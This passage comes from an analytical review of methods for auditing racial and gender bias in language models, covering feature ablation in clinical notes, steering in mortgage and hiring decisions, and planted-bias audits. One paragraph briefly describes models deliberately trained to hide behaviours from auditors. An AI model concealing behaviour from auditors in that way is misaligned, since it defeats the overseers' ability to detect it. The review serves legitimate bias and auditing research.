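| Pain medication | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | none | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | Gemma-2-9B | −0.20 | none | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant, though most were modest. A gap of 0.15 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $e^{0.15}\approx1.16$. If a model were equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No" for a white patient, the probability of "Yes" for an otherwise identical Black patient would be 54 per cent. With the fibroids gap, it would be 62 per cent. Gaps of this size rarely change the answer when the model already strongly favours one. On pain, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

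A small percentage in the last column doesn't show that ablation failed. The percentages measure how much ablation changed the whole difference between "Yes" and "No", most of which has nothing to do with race. Suppose the difference is 5.15 for the Black version of a note and 5.00 for the white version. Removing the racial gap completely would change the first number by only 0.15, or 2.9 per cent.

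Ablation removed about a sixth of the racial gap for gestational hypertension, a tenth for fibroids and none of it for the other three tasks, including cocaine abuse. Ablating race features in five consecutive layers also made little difference to the overall Yes/No scores. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

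### Why ablation did so little

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but more spread out in complex ones, where it mixes with clinical concepts. If so, removing racial information would also remove medical information that the model needs. Researchers would also have to work out whether each clinical feature was standing in for race, which would defeat much of the purpose of having readable features.

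Two other studies fit this account. The earlier *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that information about gender was concentrated in a model's middle layers, while information about race was more spread out. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined individual neurons in three other models, partly using sentences from MIMIC-III. It found that explicit terms such as "African-American" and indirect cues such as a patient's language or country of origin involved partly different neurons.

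However, Hu and colleagues found that interventions worked well when the task was to name the patient's race. In sentences where a model had made its most common error, such as classifying white patients as Asian, they eliminated the error by reversing and amplifying the neurons linked to explicit terms for the wrongly chosen race. Interventions also succeeded with invented patient descriptions, which required the model to write a race too. Perhaps success depends on whether the answer names a race, rather than on how complex the task is. Researchers could test this by asking the model to infer a patient's race from the same long notes and ablating the same features.

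Another explanation is that Ahsan and Wallace removed the wrong features. They estimated how much each race feature affected the answers, and the largest effect was only about 0.07. But they chose which features to remove by their labels, and Shan and Mueller found that the features with the most influence on a racial stereotype need not respond to race at all. Ranking all 16,000 features by how much they contribute to the gap between the two versions of a note might find better ones to remove, though other features could still compensate for their removal.

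The strongest challenge to the authors' account comes from a method that doesn't use an SAE. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations on texts about Black people and on texts about white people, and used the difference to define a race direction $u$ at each layer. They then edited every activation vector $v$:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 4 and 2, then $b=3$. Vectors with values of 3.8 and 2.1 both move to 3, while their components at right angles to $u$ stay the same. A similar edit removed differences between men and women.

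Without the edit, realistic details about an employer produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always kept them under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.48 points in Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 points in one Gemma-3 model. If information about race were thoroughly mixed with everything else, such a simple edit should have failed or done much more damage.

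Screening CVs is different from reading hospital notes, so the hiring result doesn't refute the account for medicine. But the hiring edit covered every layer and every token, while the ablation removed a few features from at most five layers. Racial information could have reached the answer through the parts the ablation left alone. That explanation seems at least as likely as entanglement with clinical concepts, and applying the hiring edit to the hospital notes would test it directly.

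Features found in one kind of text may not control decisions in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) trained a method to find the part of the activations that carries an applicant's race in university admissions, using an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Averaging that part across races reduced their measure of bias by 57 per cent. The same edit also reduced bias in hiring decisions. But when they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of prose, the edited model rejected almost everyone. The part they edited had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much besides race.

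### Crime at the feature's ordinary strength

In *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, a Northeastern University news article about the work, Ahsan says that the tool can light up to show that race is "informing the output". The experiments on real notes don't support using the feature this way. A feature for African-American ethnicity should be active when a note calls the patient African-American, but removing it along with the other race features left the gap for cocaine abuse unchanged. A doctor who saw the feature activate would know that the model had detected the patient's race, but not whether race had affected the answer.

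For prison, shootings and violence, the study measured what activates the feature but not whether the feature, at its ordinary strength, changes the model's text. The closest test, on belligerence, relied on steering. For cocaine abuse, the only crime-related subject in the ablation tests, the feature strongly affected which race the model gave to an invented patient but had no measurable effect on the gap between Black and white patients in real notes.

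The missing test would take little extra work, because Ahsan and Wallace already have its parts. They could add "African-American" or "white" to the same 500 hospital summaries and ask about belligerence without steering the model. If the model answered "Yes" only for the Black version in 30 pairs and only for the white version in 10, the difference would be 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 6.5, so 500 pairs would be enough to detect it. They could then ablate the race feature and ask again. If the difference shrank, and ablating equally active features had no such effect, the race feature would be contributing to an association between Black patients and violence in the model's ordinary answers.

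## Interpreting disagreement between a model's internals and its answers

An auditor who tests both a model's internals and its answers can get results that seem to conflict. Some models have clearly different activations for two racial groups and still make the same decisions about both. Another model gives answers that look racially biased, although it seems to process "black" and "white" as colours. Each conflict has several possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

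### Four combinations

| Internal association | Output bias | Possible explanations | Tests that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The association produces the bias, or the training text led to both separately | Ablate the association at its ordinary strength, with matched controls, and repeat the output test |
| Found | Not found | The model doesn't use the association in this task, another part of the model cancels its effect, or the output test is too small or too narrow | Collect more answers, try other tasks, and ablate one layer at a time to see whether a gap appears |
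| Not found | Found | The internal test missed the association or looked for the wrong concept, the bias comes from another part of the system, or the answers reflect something other than the group | Trace the output gap back through the model, change one component at a time, and name the group unambiguously |
| Not found | Not found | The model has no bias of this kind, or both tests are too weak | Run both tests on models with a known bias |

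A test of the model's internals or of its answers can miss a real effect, so a negative result on either doesn't prove that there is no effect. Some output tests also count a refusal as a fair answer, although a refusal doesn't show how the model would have treated the two groups.

When tests of a model's internals and its answers both find an association, one result may not explain the other. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions and measured, layer by layer, how training had changed each group's effect on hiring odds. At the last layer, the change was positive for race (0.440) and gender (0.267) but slightly negative for disability (−0.083). Disability was also the least represented of the three in the safety part of one model's training data. The same training examples could have changed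 the internals and the decisions separately, so an ablation test is still needed to check whether the internal changes caused the changes in decisions.

When neither test finds anything, researchers can check whether the tests were sensitive enough by running them on a model with a planted bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an auditing agent look for race or gender biases that researchers had deliberately trained into medical models. How much the agent's tools revealed varied with the models' other abilities. One internal tool revealed more about a planted race bias in models that were more accurate in their medical domain (a correlation of 0.49). It revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of the base model's chat quality (−0.40).

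A single model with a planted gap is a poor check on an audit's tests. Suppose an auditor plants a 10-point gap in 20 models and the tests detect it in 18. The tests would probably have detected a 10-point gap in the model under audit, but they could easily have missed a 1-point gap.

### Removing an association or suppressing it

Developers usually deal with biased answers by training the model further. This training could remove the association from the activations, or it could suppress the association, leaving it in the activations but reducing its effect on the answers. A suppressed association might affect answers again in a task that the training did not cover.

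Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, tried to tell the two apart in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models continued neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse", and another model judged whether each continuation made the person female, male or neither. With $n_F$, $n_M$ and $n_N$ as the three counts, the score for an occupation is

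$$\text{bias}=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}.$$

"Electrician" scored −0.90 in Llama, so nearly all the continuations Llama wrote for that occupation were about men. To measure the internal association, the researchers derived a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man", then measured how far each occupation's activations extended along it. They used the same sentences for both measurements, and the two rankings of occupations agreed closely.

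They then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. The score for "electrician" fell to −0.17, but the occupations still differed along the gender direction by more than one would expect from 200 random directions. The training had therefore weakened the association without completely removing it. The internal ranking also still matched the original bias, but a ranking doesn't show how large the scores are. The order would be the same even if training had cut every score to a fifth.

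Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the gender direction from every layer to test whether the model used it. In the original model, *polarization*, a measure of how widely scores vary across occupations, fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The gendered text depended on this direction, but the edit may have removed more than stereotypes. The direction comes from words such as "she" and "he", so the edited model might be unable to keep track of anyone's gender. One could check whether it still writes "she" after "My sister is an electrician".

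A prompt intended to bring the stereotypes back raised polarization in the fine-tuned model to 0.39, and removing the direction lowered it to 0.11. This is weak evidence of a hidden bias, because a model must represent stereotypes to produce them on request or to criticise them. The results for ordinary writing are more worrying, because fine-tuning reduced polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for English learners but not in bedtime stories about the same occupations.

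Some conflicts between a model's internals and its answers do not come from this kind of training. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. In the middle layers, the activations for hairdressers were closer to female words than to male ones. But when the models had to guess the workers' gender, they called 88 to 97 per cent of the hairdressers male.

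In one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, the female association also faded in the late layers of the base version, though less strongly, so instruction tuning increased the mismatch but did not create it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also sorted the occupations by the direction of both measures, and found none that had a male internal association but mostly female answers. For hairdressers, the two measures showed biases in opposite directions, so a test that recorded only whether each measure found a bias would have wrongly counted them as agreeing.

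### Equal mortgage approvals

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, describes a model that made equal decisions for Black and White mortgage applicants even though its activations differed by race. The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model could only answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

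The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the test rules out a large gap in this task. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" could reveal a preference too weak to change a decision, but it showed no significant racial gap either.

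To look inside the model, Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at the last token of each application and averaged the difference within pairs:

$$\mu_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(h_{\ell,i}^{\text{Black}}-h_{\ell,i}^{\text{White}}\big)$$

The length of this vector grew from about zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 at the end. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it just before answering.

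But the residual stream also tends to grow as each layer adds to it. The difference was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it barely grew in relative terms. The final drop could also be an artefact, because the study's software library normally returns the last layer's activations after the final rescaling step, which can shrink the whole vector. Measuring the difference before that step, as a share of the size of the activations, would show whether the model suppresses it.

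The study also looked for the difference with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at four layers, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. It ranked features by how much their activation varied with race after accounting for the financial details and the county. The top features had no apparent connection with race. The information could be spread over many features, or the dictionaries could be too small to capture it. An audit that relied on feature labels would have missed the difference.

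### Steering in one direction

Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference vector to the activations, multiplied by up to 40, to see whether it could change decisions. At layers 18 to 24, the highest multiplier turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names into denials. But moving the activations for denied applicants with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals. They take this as evidence of a hidden bias that works in only one direction.

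Whether steering flips a decision depends on the applicant's starting score as well as on how far steering moves it. Suppose that adding the vector lowers the approval score (the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B") by 4, and subtracting it raises the score by 4. If approved applicants start at 3 and denied ones at −8, adding the vector flips every approval and subtracting it flips no denials, even though the score moves equally far in both directions. Reporting the change in the score would avoid this problem.

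Tripathy and Buckmann also moved approved Black applicants towards the White average and denied White applicants towards the Black average, and few decisions changed. They expected a model without directional bias to flip approvals at similar rates for both races. But if the vector only lowers the approval score when added and raises it when subtracted, these two tests push applicants further towards the decision they already have. The only surprising result is the lack of new approvals for denied Black applicants, which could be because their scores started far below the cutoff.

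Two other instruction-tuned models also approved the two groups at similar rates. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best in the opposite direction, when it moved applicants with Black names towards the White average. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable flips, and at the layers where it had an effect, the two permitted answers together had less than half the probability, a sign that the intervention had disrupted the model. If the cause were a stereotype that all three models had learned from similar text, it should push them in the same direction, so the opposite results for Gemma and Qwen count against that explanation.

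### Forty times the normal difference

Replacing a White name with a Black one moves the activations by $\mu_\ell$ on average, which is equivalent to a steering strength of 1. This replacement left the approval rate almost unchanged. The lowest strength Tripathy and Buckmann tested was 5, and the near-total reversal came at 40. When $\mu_\ell$ is about 1 per cent as long as the activation, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40 per cent as long as the activation. The steering result therefore shows what researchers could make the model do, but not that race influences its decisions on real applications.

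A large push might work through a part of the model that affects behaviour only during an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a part a *hidden pathway*.

Steering can produce the expected answer without recreating the model's usual internal state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a task in which a model has to keep track of a changing value. Steering produced the intended next value in 64.3 per cent of new examples, but the steering vector differed from a direct edit to the stored value. It was 2.19 times as long, and only 5.7 to 13.4 per cent of its squared length lay in the directions where the researchers had located that value.

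*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found less cause for concern when it tested standard interventions, such as copying activations from another prompt. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare, but confirming this for the mortgage model would require repeating the check on it at a strength of 40.

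Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test using difference vectors computed from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors reversed far fewer approvals, but they were much shorter than the race vector, and the draft does not report scaling them to match. A placebo vector a fifth as long would need a strength of 40 to give the same push as the race vector at a strength of 8. The comparison needs vectors of equal length, as with the matched random directions in earlier steering tests.

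Averaging would also make the placebo vectors short, because most differences cancel out when both names in each pair are drawn at random from the same list. Averaging keeps any consistent difference between the Black and White lists, including differences in how common the names are or how many tokens they contain. A better placebo would compare two fixed lists of names associated with the same race, one of common names and one of rare names.

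Vector length is also a problem in another of their tests. When they added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24, a strength of only 10 reversed every approval. They argue that the late layers must still contain racial information relevant to the decision. But the vector from layer 46 is longer than the one from layer 24, so adding it at the same strength changes the activations more.

If part of Gemma cancels a racial bias, researchers should be able to detect this without amplifying anything. They could remove the racial difference at one layer at a time, by moving both groups to their midpoint as Karvonen and Marks did, and compare approvals within pairs. If one part of the model had been favouring denial for Black names and another part offsetting it, removing only the first effect would produce a gap in favour of Black names. If approvals stayed equal at every layer, the model would more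 likely be registering the names but not using race for this decision.

The base model approved every application regardless of credit risk, so we have no evidence that its decisions had a racial gap for instruction tuning to suppress.

### Different scores, similar hiring rates

Fuentes and Mueller found a similar conflict in hiring in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026). They computed a direction for expertise by subtracting average activations on sentences by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from those on sentences by experts. They then had three instruction-tuned models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job, based on 111 CVs with names changed to signal race and gender. The models' scores along the expertise direction differed between groups, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly.

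The expertise direction can affect decisions. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 24.8 per cent. But in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a group's score poorly predicts how that model will treat the group.

The hiring test may also have been too small to detect a moderate gap. For two independent groups of 111 decisions, with a hiring rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around their difference extends about 13 percentage points either way. Comparing the same CV under different names would narrow that interval. Llama also hired 95.3 per cent of candidates without steering, which left little room for one group to do better than another. Including more borderline candidates would better test whether the model's internals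 and decisions disagree.

### Biased pairings without race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report the opposite conflict in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B using the words "black" and "white". In explicit questions, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit questions, adapted from Bai and colleagues' pairing test, they had the model match the words itself. Other questions used guilt or negative traits instead of weapons.

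| Answers linking black with the negative item | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit questions | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit questions | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Instruction tuning made the model reject most of the explicit statements but produce the stereotyped pairing more often. Sun and colleagues suggest that the tuned model treats "black" and "white" as colours in the pairing task, and that its training against racial stereotypes has no effect there because its activations don't represent the question as being about race.

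They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching. They asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, then replaced the placeholder's activations with those of "black" and "white" from the pairing task. Averaging over layers, they calculated

$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P(\text{colour})-\Delta P(\text{race}),$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in the probability of each answer. A positive score means that the activations favour colour. The tuned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). With names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022, with little preference for either meaning.

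Sun and colleagues then made race explicit inside the tuned model by taking the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the pairing task. The share of stereotyped answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, and the insertion worked best in early layers. But a model answering at random would give stereotyped answers 50 per cent of the time, so any edit that disrupted the model could also lower the share. Inserting the same words' activations from "Colour: black and white" would be a useful control.

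Fine-tuning gives stronger support. After training on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms, the model gave stereotyped pairings 42.4 per cent of the time and often mentioned race in its answers. Training only the early layers had almost the same effect. In a further check, that model failed to give a clear answer to only 3.7 per cent of questions, so evasive answers probably don't explain the drop in stereotyped pairings.

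Most of the evidence about internals comes from the 8B model, while the contrast between explicit and implicit questions comes from the 70B model. The tuned 8B model agreed with 61.1 per cent of the explicit stereotypes, so its safety training was far from reliable even on direct questions.

A more basic objection is that the model may be reading "black" as a colour, in which case matching it with "revolver" may have nothing to do with Black people. Many guns are black, and English uses the word in negative phrases such as "a black mood". Sun and colleagues' own results support this. The 70B model still made stereotyped pairings 93.6 per cent of the time when the words were stated to be colours, but using names lowered the rate to 38.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

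Sun and colleagues count an association as bias if a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. This definition is reasonable for text that people will read, since "black" next to "guilty" can be offensive whatever computation produced it. But the names are better evidence of how the model treats Black people, and they show no bias against Black people in this task. A further test could use sentences where "black" clearly describes a person, such as "One defendant was black and the other was white", and ask the model to match each defendant with a verdict.

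Here the internal test correctly found little sign of race. Because it searched only for racial features, it would not have detected an association between the *colour* black and guilt, which could produce the same pairings.

### A crime association in added layers

An auditor can also look in the wrong part of a system. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT, an image system that highlights the region matching a written prompt. SteerViT connects an existing image model to an existing text model through newly trained adapter layers, leaving both models unchanged.

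SteerViT selected the Black person from four people of different races 9.2 percentage points more often when prompted with crime words than with occupation words (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 17.2). The difference was 2.6 points on real photographs. In the text model, crime words were no closer to "Black" than occupation words were. Without a prompt, the image model did not attend more to the Black woman in pictures of four women. The captions used to train the adapters never included "criminal" or "thief".

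Azizi and colleagues traced the bias to the last two of the six adapter layers. When those two received the crime prompt and the earlier layers received "the person", the system reproduced 93 per cent of the difference. Turning off one of the two reduced the difference from 9.2 to 0.5 points, but also made the system worse at finding what prompts described. An audit of either original model alone could have missed the crime association, which appeared only in the combined system.

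### Whether to audit internals

One argument for auditing internals is that output tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. After Bouchouchi and colleagues' fine-tuning, tests on short sentences would have suggested that the gender bias was largely gone. The association that remained in the activations was a reason to test further. But testing the stories directly would also have revealed the bias in them, and only that test could measure its size.

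Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that image search and automated screening often reuse a model's activations directly. As with the news recommender described earlier, auditing the model's written answers would miss any harm in these systems, but testing the final rankings would find it.

Steering may also expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used it in four simulated high-stakes decision tasks and found that predictions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where standard output tests suggested little or no bias. Tripathy and Buckmann report that changed instructions or a little further training could produce a racial gap in approvals, although the same methods might produce a gap based on any detail the model can read from an application. Such results matter for a developer who expects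 customers to modify a model, but they measure how easily the model could become biased, not how it behaves now.

Some evidence counts against relying on tools that examine a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing methods on 56 models that researchers had trained to hide particular behaviours. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that examined only answers, especially ones that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the agent's results. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that planted behaviours come from narrow training, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps find them will help with behaviours that arise naturally. Likewise, a tool that fails on planted behaviours might still help with natural ones.

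Treating every internal difference between groups as a fault could also do harm. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, studied classifiers whose internal representations had to look the same for every group. If a fraction $\pi_0$ of one group and $\pi_1$ of another have the outcome the classifier predicts, equal rates of positive predictions force the two error rates to satisfy

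$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|.$$

If 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have a disease, for example, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. On a census dataset, making the representations nearly identical reduced the gap in positive predictions from 0.40 to 0.04, but it widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40 and made the classifier less accurate. An auditor should therefore not fail a model just because a probe can detect someone's group. This argument doesn't justify using race in the mortgage task, though, because the paired applications have the same financial details.

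Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators supplement output tests with internal ones. A lender's supplier might have to show that adding a racial difference vector at important layers does not systematically change the model's decisions. Without further rules, Llama 3.1 could pass such a test because steering broke its answers, and Gemma could fail because the added vector was far larger than the internal change any name produces. The regulator would need to specify the steering strength, require placebo vectors of equal length, and exclude results where the model stops answering properly.

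A better use of an internal finding is to decide which output tests to run next. For the mortgage model, the racial difference in the activations is a good reason to test more applications near the approval cutoff, and to have the model write summaries and letters as well as choose between "A" and "B". If those tests show a gap, ablating the racial difference in the activations at its ordinary strength could help explain the gap. If they show none, the supplier can report how large a gap the tests could have missed, which is more useful to a lender than a measurement of the activations at layer 46.
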